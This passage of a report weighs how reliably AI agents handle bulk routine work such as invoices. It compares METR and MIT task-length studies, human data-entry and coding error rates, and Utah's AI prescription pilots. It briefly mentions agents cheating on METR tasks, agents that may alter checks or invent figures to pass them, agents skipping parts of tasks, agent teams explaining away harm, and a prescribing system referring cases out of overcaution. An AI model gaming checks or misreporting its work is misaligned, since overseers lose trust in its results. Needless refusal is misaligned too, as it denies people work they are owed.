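Meyerson and colleagues accept that a short program could solve the 20-disk puzzle without any model calls, but they wanted to test whether models themselves can carry out very long tasks. An office isn't running that test, so it should pay for voting only on steps that need a model.

A program can add up invoices, so a model doesn't need to do the adding itself. A model that adds each amount correctly 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of getting the total of 1,000 amounts right. If it instead writes a program that has a 95% chance of being correct, the total also has a 95% chance of being right, as long as the amounts entered are correct. The office can test the program on last month's invoices before relying on it, and a working program will treat the ten-thousandth invoice the same way as the first.

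A faulty program repeats its fault consistently, so tests need to include every kind of document, but they don't need thousands of examples of each.

It usually works best for the model to read the document and choose the account, and for programs to do the arithmetic, detect duplicates, count the entries and write to the ledger. In MAKER, too, ordinary code passes on the positions and counts the votes. Code helps less when a task is mainly reading and rewriting, as in the document-editing tests where tools for running programs did not raise scores.

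Each step that needs a model can go to a separate call or agent that receives only one invoice and the rules. Voting is then affordable. At MAKER's projected price of a third of a cent per decision, voting on five fields of 1,000 invoices would cost about $17, or about $170 if an invoice cost ten times as much to read as a puzzle position.

The office could also process each invoice only twice, accept the entries that match and send the others to a clerk. If the model is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, then per 1,000 invoices the clerk receives about 20 and the office accepts, on average, no more than 0.1 wrong entries. If half the mistakes recur on every attempt, the clerk receives about ten invoices and the office accepts five wrong entries.

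### Checks that let the agent try again

A check is more useful than a vote when it compares the answer with something outside the model. On an invoice, for example, the net amount and the tax have to add up to the total. The supplier and price should match the purchase order, and the ledger's balance should match the bank's. If an entry fails a check, the agent can try again until it passes.

How well this works depends on how many wrong answers pass. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right and b the chance that a wrong answer passes the check. If right answers always pass and the attempts are independent, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

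(1 − p) × b / (p + (1 − p) × b).

| Chance that one attempt is right | Accepted answers that are wrong, if 10% of errors pass | If 1% of errors pass |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 47% | 8% |

Passing the same check is much weaker evidence of a correct answer when the item is difficult. An agent that nearly always gets an invoice wrong keeps trying until it produces either the right answer or a wrong one that the check misses. An office should therefore limit the number of attempts and send items that still fail to a clerk. It should also watch for agents that alter the check or invent a figure to pass it.

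Some decisions, such as the choice of account, have no simple test, so a model may have to check them. How many errors it catches then depends heavily on what it is asked. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compared two ways of checking solutions to mathematics problems. In the first, a model repeatedly judged whether the whole solution was right, and the judgements were put to a vote. In the second, the model proposed specific errors and then tested whether each was real. With the same number of tokens, and with no more than 5% of correct solutions rejected, the first method caught 41% of the wrong solutions and the second caught 86%. For an invoice, this suggests asking the checker to name a wrong field and quote the evidence instead of asking whether the entry looks right. However, the experiment used about 128,000 tokens per solution, and an invoice check would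 have to use far fewer.

### Very large tasks with cheap tests

Programming tasks show how much an agent can do when its work is easy to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates models' *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. For programming tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need no new ideas, he put it somewhere between a month and several years as of March 2026. That was around 20 times as long as on the more varied tasks of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

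The explanation is that the agent writes a set of tests, runs its program against them, fixes what fails and repeats. A bad decision does little harm if later tests reveal it, so errors don't compound as they do in a chain of unchecked steps. If several agents write tests separately, one misunderstanding is less likely to affect both the program and all its tests.

Greenblatt also tried this on two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. After he spent an hour or two writing guidance, much of it reusable, the agents produced what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work. One result matched or nearly matched a commercial product in some respects, but had bugs and lacked some features.

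These are one researcher's estimates, based partly on unnamed projects, and they describe a 50% success rate. Greenblatt thought the horizon at 90% success was much shorter and expected it to be hours or days, rather than months, at the end of 2026. The agents wrote low-quality code and often chose poor priorities or stopped too early. In earlier trials with Claude Opus 4.5, the agent often skipped large parts of a task. Greenblatt could work around much of this with better instructions and software that kept the agents going, but an agent processing a pile of invoices would need the same measures to stop it from skipping some.

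MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, provides firmer evidence. Agents must rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the source code, and their output must match the original program's exactly, including on tests the agents haven't seen. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that this would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. Some of the original programs may have been in the models' training data, though agents also rebuilt several that passed a screen for memorisation.

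Models often failed long tasks even with exact tests. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 had the best score on one programming benchmark, 56%, and that every model failed the most complex tasks. One run cost $2,600. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest programs would take an engineer weeks to months. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in June, so newer models may do better.

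### Who checks the whole?

Splitting work among agents can leave nobody responsible for testing the combined result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets on the test data, so the agents had to choose between catching more cases and keeping costs down.

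With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Using a stronger model therefore did not prevent the gap on this task. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

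The records of the sepsis runs suggest why teams did worse than single agents. Each programmer on a team received one part of the program, and teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, so they noticed the missed patients less often. When an agent on a team did notice, it was more likely than a single agent to treat the problem as someone else's or explain it away. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for whether anyone had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it reduced the gap to 4 points. The same adjustment explained much less of the gap on the news task.

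Having the programmers or the manager review each part before accepting it didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only with some models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document stating what the finished system had to achieve, and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, the two changes together raised the average score by 32 points over the ordinary team. Appointing the responsible programmer alone raised it by 26 points, mainly by restoring testing and repair. The document alone raised it by 15 points but didn't increase testing, so it probably worked by making the agents more cautious.

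The study covers only Claude models, and a lower safety score partly reflects a different choice between two incompatible goals rather than a mistake. But its lesson about testing the whole also applies to bookkeeping. If one agent reads the invoices, another assigns the accounts and a third posts the entries, each can complete its part and the ledger can still fail to match the bank's records. One agent should be responsible for the final balance, with a written list of what has to agree and permission to reopen any entry.

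## How does success change with task length, and how fast is it rising?

An office could wait for a model that makes fewer mistakes instead of paying for votes and checks, but two sets of evidence suggest very different waits. In METR's tests, agents fail much more often on longer tasks, though the length of task they can manage doubles every few months. In an MIT study, workers rated AI answers to long job tasks almost as highly as answers to short ones, but the failure rate halves only every two to three years.

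### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Most of its tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each agent attempts every task six times. A two-hour task is one that takes a person two hours, and agents that complete it are usually several times faster.

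METR then fits a curve to each agent's results. In the form that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out, the chance p of completing a task of t minutes follows

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t),

where α reflects how capable the agent is and β how steeply its success falls with length. The left side is 0 when p is 50% and 1.39 when p is 80%. The 50% horizon is therefore the length at which log₂(t) = α/β, and the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). With β at 1, that factor is 2.6. With β at 0.4, it is 11.

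In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% success rate on tasks 14 hours 30 minutes long and an 80% success rate on tasks 1 hour 3 minutes long, a roughly 14-fold difference in length. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 50% figure as about 12 hours.

Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may come from the shape of the fitted curve. In a March note, METR (2026) explained that a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. Fitting other reasonable curves cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Together, changes of that size would shrink a 14-fold gap to about 4.5-fold. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method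 to mathematics problems, treats the curve as a convenient shape that doesn't explain why models fail.

A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

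### How reliable are the longest horizons?

When METR (2026) introduced its current set of 228 tasks in January, only 31 took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, when METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

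METR's reviewers also look for runs in which an agent cheated, and they may change those runs' scores. In June, METR (2026) reported that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. METR found that horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, or every 131 days counting only models since 2023. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if those human times are systematically wrong. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested.

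In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Growth is still exponential on some capabilities, but when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff didn't consider any of them useful. OpenAI reported the same week that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

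Naam (2026) estimates the size of that difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations convert scores on a general index into METR's hours, so they aren't METR's own measurements, and research at an AI company is much less routine than bookkeeping. Still, these gaps are a good reason not to assume that a 12-hour horizon means AI can do 12 hours of any office job.

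### A thousand short tasks are not a long task

METR chose long tasks that are hard to split into independent pieces. It counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

By this definition, posting 1,000 invoices at three minutes each is a three-minute task, although the whole batch takes a clerk 50 hours. A model with a 12-hour horizon might post all of them correctly or get 30 wrong. Carrying a running balance forward by hand is closer to METR's idea of a long task, but its steps are far easier than those in debugging.

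An office with a batch to process therefore needs to know how often a model fails at tasks that take a person a few minutes. At that length, the time a person needs is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's results for 26 models with a curve that could bend, and found that difficulty for AI barely rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes. A rise in a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

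METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. Estimating how long those horizons are requires a theory of how agents fail.

### A constant failure rate

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest such theory. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. If H is the 50% horizon, which is then the agent's half-life, the chance of completing a task of length t is

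p(t) = 0.5^(t/H).

This is the p^n formula with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The length of task an agent completes with probability s is H × ln(s)/ln(0.5), where H is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700.

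The table compares the prediction for 80% with METR's estimates. The forum user tdko reported GPT-5's 80% figure in 2025, and the figures for Opus 4.6 predate the correction.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

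The theory fits the first model well but fits the last, Opus 4.6, badly. The largest adjustments in METR's March note would bring Opus 4.6 to 2.1 hours, much closer to the predicted 3.0 hours.

Ord claimed only that the data gave no strong reason to assume anything more complicated than a constant rate. If the rate is roughly constant, a likely explanation is that long tasks consist of many subtasks, failing any one of them fails the whole task, and agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes.

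### A failure rate that falls

Gus Hamilton then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how long parts last:

p(t) = exp(−(t/L)^k).

L sets the length scale, and k determines how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model and usually close to 0.6. It changed little from older models to newer ones, so progress came from increases in L. For people, k was about 0.37.

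Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A model with a given 50% horizon is better at very long tasks and worse at short ones than a constant hazard rate implies. The table shows the difference for a model with a 12-hour horizon.

| Length of task | Constant rate | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99.5% | 96.5% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 86% |
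| 4 hours | 79% | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 20% |

The constant failure rate implies about five failures in a batch of 1,000 five-minute items, and a 99% horizon of ten minutes. The falling rate implies about 35 failures and a 99% horizon of 37 seconds.

These figures are extrapolated from software tasks and depend heavily on the choice of curve. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but Ord reports that the Weibull curve predicts a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, and he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

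A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also produce a falling failure rate, even if the agent doesn't become more careful as it works. Ord's first paper noted this in a footnote. Suppose half of the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half 0.1%. The average risk at the start is 0.55% per minute. After 300 minutes, the agent has failed at nearly all the riskier tasks, and the average risk among the tasks still running is about 0.16% per minute, even though the risk of each task hasn't changed.

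GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third, which suggests that mixing is at least part of the explanation. Mixing would also reconcile METR's data with the running-sum experiments, where the risk of a mistake rose as a single chain went on. It would be good news for an office, because failures concentrated in a few kinds of document are easier to find and avoid.

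### Worker ratings of 6,000 job tasks

METR's evidence comes from software, while *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT's FutureTech group, covers ordinary jobs. The researchers started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people in each occupation do. They used GPT-4 to select the tasks where a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%, then used GPT-5 to write concrete examples of about 150 words, each with all the information needed to do the work.

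For each example, five of 41 models wrote an answer of at most 700 words. The models dated from June 2023 to August 2025. A worker in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the five answers from 1 to 9 and estimated how long the task would take a person. The worker was not told that AI had written the answers. A score of 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the responses first collected, because of failed attention checks and similar problems, and ended up with 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks.

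Workers judged 60% of the answers usable without edits. About 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The share of usable answers ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only the written part of the job. The share was 63.9% in office and administrative support.

Length made surprisingly little difference. The fitted curve for a task of T minutes is

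ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T),

which gives about 70% at five minutes, 63% at one hour and 57% at ten hours. Near the average success rate, a task ten times as long costs about 6.6 percentage points. For office and administrative work the loss is only about 3.4 points, and in roughly half of the job families the researchers couldn't detect any effect of length.

A curve this flat means models do better at long tasks than METR's results suggest, but worse at short ones. Even the best models didn't reach 80% success on tasks longer than about five minutes during the period studied, whereas GPT-5's 80% horizon in METR's tests was 25 minutes. However, MIT's scale can count work as a failure even when it contains no mistakes. For example, a worker might want to rewrite a letter because of its tone, which wouldn't be a reason to rewrite a correct invoice entry.

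### The trend to 2030

In the second quarter of 2024, the best models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded at more than 70%. The success rate rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and the failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on task length. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, while larger models had their biggest advantage over smaller models on short tasks.

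Mertens and colleagues also calculated that the task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. They point out that comparing this with METR's 131 days (about 4.3 months) is misleading, because their curve is nearly flat, so a tiny rise in success greatly increases the task length at a given rate. Near a 60% success rate, doubling the task length requires a gain of about 2 percentage points on their curve and about 8 on METR's.

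If models keep improving at the pace of 2024 and 2025 and the curve keeps its shape, the best models in 2030 will complete most of these tasks at a usable standard 88% to 97% of the time, with longer tasks towards the lower end. The range is 85% to 96% for average-worker quality and 78% to 91% for better than average. Mertens and colleagues regard the projection as an upper bound, because growth in computing power and progress in algorithms may slow. A second type of curve gave similar results.

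No model in the study is newer than August 2025, so the projection hasn't been tested directly. It implies a success rate of about 78% on 90-minute tasks by late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the office tests fall on both sides of that figure, at 98% for short edits to a supplied file and 62.5% for requests in a cluttered folder, but those tests use different tasks and grading. Hong reported that new models fail to meet Epoch AI's employee standard. This doesn't contradict the projection, because the tasks involve real files and the standard is higher than "minimally sufficient". But it does show that a usable answer to a 150-word description can fall well short of doing the job itself.

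### Why are the slopes so different?

Mertens and colleagues fitted their type of curve to METR's original data and got a slope of −1.08, compared with −0.27 for their own MIT data. An agent that succeeds at 60% of tasks of a given length would succeed at 34% of tasks ten times as long on METR's slope, and at 53% on MIT's.

The researchers ruled out two simple explanations for the difference in slope. METR's data include tasks of a few seconds that models almost always complete, but the slope was still −0.99 without the shortest tasks. Workers may also have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but their typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

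*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* (2026), a short essay by a writer with experience at METR, is a better starting point. Three of its hypotheses concern what happens as an agent keeps working. One is that the agent takes more steps, each of which could go wrong. Another is that it moves further from the short tasks it trained on and becomes more prone to self-conditioning. The third is that it has to manage its time, which current models do badly, often persisting with an approach that isn't working.

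None of these has much effect in MIT's study. The model received about 150 words and returned at most 700, whether the task would take a person one hour or ten. A ten-hour METR task requires much more work from an agent than a one-hour task. MIT's longer tasks required little more than its shorter ones, and the study excluded tasks that involve opening files or going back and forth with colleagues. This is probably the main reason for the flat curve.

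The essay's other two hypotheses are that long tasks require more judgement and more specialised knowledge. The need for judgement could affect both curves, but the work behind them is graded differently. METR's programs reject work that fails a test, while a worker reading a plausible plan for a ten-hour project may not notice what is wrong with it. According to the essay, missing knowledge probably doesn't explain much in METR's tests, because models know those fields well. The essay also cautions against simple versions of the other explanations. For example, if every extra step carried the same risk, the failure rate wouldn't fall with length as Hamilton found.

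Mertens and colleagues give a formula that fits this account. If the number of dependent steps in a task grows with task length T as T^γ, and the number of steps a model can take before a fatal mistake varies across tasks with a spread of σ, the slope of the curve is −γ/σ. The curve is flat if longer tasks have few more dependent steps than shorter ones, or if some tasks are much harder than others of the same length.

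An office can lower γ by sending each invoice to a separate call, because the number of steps per call then doesn't grow with the number of invoices.

### How long would a tenfold cut in errors take?

On MIT's trend, in which failures halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years, cutting mistakes from ten per 1,000 invoices to one would take about 7 to 9 years.

On METR's trend, how long it takes to cut failures tenfold depends on whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, a tenfold cut makes the horizon at every success level ten times as long, which takes 3.3 doublings. If the rate falls as the task goes on (k = 0.6), a horizon ten times as long cuts failures on a given short task only fourfold. A tenfold cut then requires a horizon about 46 times as long, or 5.5 doublings.

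| Trend | If the failure rate is constant | If it falls (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| METR, doubling every 131 days (since 2023) | 1.2 years | 2.0 years |
| METR, doubling every 196 days (2019 to 2025) | 1.8 years | 3.0 years |

Horizons may grow faster or slower than this. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that they had recently grown about tenfold a year, but predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the computing budget.

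Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Invoice entries are just as easy to check, so the same kind of training could improve how models post invoices if developers choose to provide it. But METR's trend mostly reflects models learning to do things they couldn't do before. An accounts office needs models to stop making occasional mistakes on things they can already do, and the Princeton researchers found that consistency rose more slowly than accuracy.

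A tenfold drop in invoice mistakes within one to three years is therefore plausible, but an office shouldn't rely on it. A check that catches nine in ten mistakes achieves the same reduction immediately.

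## How does AI compare with people on routine work done in bulk?

Before an office decides that an AI system's ten wrong invoices in 1,000 are too many, it should check how many its clerks get wrong. Much of the measured evidence on human accuracy comes from medicine, where a mistyped digit can change the result of a trial and a wrong code can change what a hospital is paid.

### Typing and copying

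*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. The table gives the share of fields that were wrong under each method. The last column is a calculation that applies those rates to invoices with five fields each, assuming that mistakes are independent.

| Method | Fields wrong | Invoices with a mistake, per 1,000 |
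|---|---|---|
| One person types each form | 0.29% | 14 |
| Two people type it and a third settles differences | 0.14% | 7 |
| A machine scans it | 0.74% | 36 |
| A person finds the data in a medical record | 6.57% | 288 |

Error rates in individual studies ranged from 2 to 2,784 errors per 10,000 fields. Some of that spread comes from different ways of counting, which can change an error rate by a factor of two or more.

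On tidy material, the best AI agents are already about as accurate as a typist. Four of them lost at most 0.5% of the points on 50 of Artificial Analysis' browser tasks, though 50 tasks are too few to tell whether they are more or less accurate than a careful typist.

The pooled figures make a second typist look only moderately useful, but they compare studies that used different forms. *Preventing human error* (Barchard and Pace, 2011) compared the methods directly by randomly assigning 195 students to type 30 data sheets once, type them once and check the entries by eye, or type them twice. Checking by eye left about 30 times as many errors as typing twice, and was not significantly better than typing once. A manager who checks AI entries by eye may therefore improve their accuracy very little.

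### Choosing codes and reading documents

Picking an account for an invoice is more like clinical coding, which involves reading a patient's record and assigning standard codes for the diagnoses and treatments. People are much less accurate at this than at typing. *Automated clinical coding* reports average accuracy of about 83% in the UK, with studies ranging from 50% to 98%. Scottish coders, who typically code 60 cases a day, chose the right three-digit code for the main condition 92.5% of the time and the right four-digit code 88.8% of the time.

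Stricter scoring gives far worse results. *Potential loss of revenue due to errors in clinical coding* reports that a senior coder at a Malaysian teaching hospital recoded 464 records and found at least one error in 89% of them. The errors put about two thirds of the 464 records in the wrong payment group. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* cites a consultancy's review that recommended changes in 16% of cases in Maryland hospital data.

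Extracting facts from long documents is also difficult. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites an estimate that one person extracting data from journal articles makes errors about 30% of the time, regardless of experience, if any small discrepancy counts as an error. In the Zurich tweet study, the trained coders disagreed on how to label 6% to 21% of the tweets.

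By human standards, an AI system that was right 90% of the time would therefore be very poor at typing but acceptable at clinical coding. Its accuracy would also be hard to measure, because if two competent people disagree on one item in ten, an answer key written by either of them isn't reliable enough to distinguish 92% accuracy from 96%.

### Tiredness, practice and checks

Office workers type more slowly and less accurately as the day goes on, but seem to recover overnight. Breaks don't necessarily reduce output. TUC's *extra screen breaks are healthy and productive* describes a US government study of 51 data-entry clerks, who made up for the time lost to four extra five-minute breaks a day by typing faster.

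Practice can take months to reduce people's errors. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* reports that data-entry error rates in a vaccine trial in the Philippines took six to seven months to settle, and that some forms had much higher rates than others. A model that processes each invoice in a separate call doesn't tire during the day, but it also doesn't improve over the months unless somebody rewrites its instructions or replaces it.

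Organisations that process a lot of data expect mistakes and look for them where they are likely. In a study of depression after stroke, *The Stroke Outcomes Study 2 (SOS2)*, staff re-entered a 10% sample and found an error rate of 9.6%. Four fifths of the errors involved one interview form, whose scores somebody had to copy from a 32-page schedule onto a separate sheet. Staff then checked that form for every remaining patient.

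Programs can also choose what people check. *Development and Evaluation of a Metadata-Driven Rule Repository and Daily Screening System* describes fixed rules that screened 17,138 items of Korean hospital coding and flagged 576. Coders confirmed 50 of those as errors, or about one in 12. The 50 don't include any errors that the rules missed.

Many of the mistakes that get through do little harm. In four trials of a drug against intestinal worms, double data entry reduced the number of errors but had only a limited effect on the results, according to *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*. This doesn't carry over to work such as paying suppliers, where errors don't average out as they do in a trial.

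### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah provides unusually detailed evidence from live use because the state publishes its agreements with AI companies. Since January 2026, a system from Doctronic has processed requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. In the first phase, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacist.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results for the first five months as percentages. The table converts them to counts per 1,000 requests.

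| What the system did | What the physicians thought | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | First wanted more information, second agreed with the system | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Passed the case to a physician | This was appropriate | 193 |
| Passed the case to a physician | This was overly cautious | 87 |

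If the system had acted alone on its recommendations, it would have finished 72% of the requests without a person. About 3% of those renewals would have gone out without either physician's agreement. Those renewals would not necessarily have been harmful, because the first physician objected that something was missing, such as a laboratory result. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident in about three months of live use. Doctronic had rated the disagreements up to that point between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk".

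The 3% figure is probably too favourable. A second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, so the second review could only reduce the number of disagreements. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered, so they might not have noticed if it failed to ask about a new symptom. They worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for any of these figures.

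Whether 91% agreement with the first physician is good depends on how often physicians agree with each other. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* calls for companies to include this comparison in their public reports. In the five-month results, second physicians overruled the first on about six of every 100 recommended renewals, and they did not review the 91 that the first had approved. Two physicians would therefore disagree on at least about 6% of these cases, compared with 9% for the system and the first physician. The system may be close to the human standard for this task, although a 9% error rate would be very poor for typing.

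The system's referrals to physicians also have a downside. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would reduce the number of unnecessary referrals, of which there were 87, but it could also increase the number of approved renewals that neither physician supported, of which there were 22.

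In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot, saying it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The state kept the pilot going but changed some of its terms. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The system originally needed 250 filled prescriptions in total to move to the second phase, in which renewals can go straight to a pharmacist, but each group of drugs now needs 250 of its own.

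The second change makes a large difference because 250 prescriptions spread over about 190 drugs average 1.3 per drug, so a group of rarely requested drugs could have moved on with almost no testing. If one group has 250 error-free prescriptions, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.2% on its error rate.

### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions, not just renewals. Adults with mild or moderate acne fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone, and the system can choose only from approved creams and gels. Fixed rules block or refer certain patients, including anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne.

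The pilot loosens its supervision in stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
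3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral.

The state's page gives the same account. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. The pilot moves to the next stage only if the system reaches 95% agreement with physicians and causes no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing. A critical failure at any point returns the pilot to full review.

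Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. This is the company's own figure, and it measures agreement with clinicians, not how often the system was wrong.

If the state applied the 95% target to exactly 100 prescriptions, the system could have at most five disagreements. A system whose true agreement rate was 90% would pass only 6% of the time, but one at 93% would pass 29% of the time. One at 96%, which exceeds the target, would fail 21% of the time. The first stage can therefore detect a system well below the target, but it can't reliably distinguish one slightly below the target from one that meets it.

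It also provides little information about rare mistakes. If one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, there is a 90% chance that the first 100 contain none. Even after 500 correct prescriptions in the second stage, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.6%, or six mistakes in 1,000. The second stage is still much more informative than the first, but the patient may have been using the wrong cream for a week before a physician sees the case.

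### What a 10% sample can detect

In the third stage, a sample has to stand in for everything else. If a physician checks a share f of the prescriptions at random and m of them are wrong, the chance that the sample contains no wrong ones is approximately

(1 − f)^m.

The table assumes 1,000 prescriptions a month, an invented figure, of which the physician checks 100.

| Wrong prescriptions in the month | Chance that the sample contains none | Average number left outside the sample |
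|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 59% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 35% | 9 |
| 30 | 4% | 27 |

When 3% of the prescriptions are wrong, checking a 10% sample will usually show that there is a problem, but it will miss nine tenths of the wrong prescriptions on average. Likewise, an accounts office that checks 100 of its 1,000 invoices can judge whether to trust the batch, but it has to find any mistakes in the other 900 some other way.

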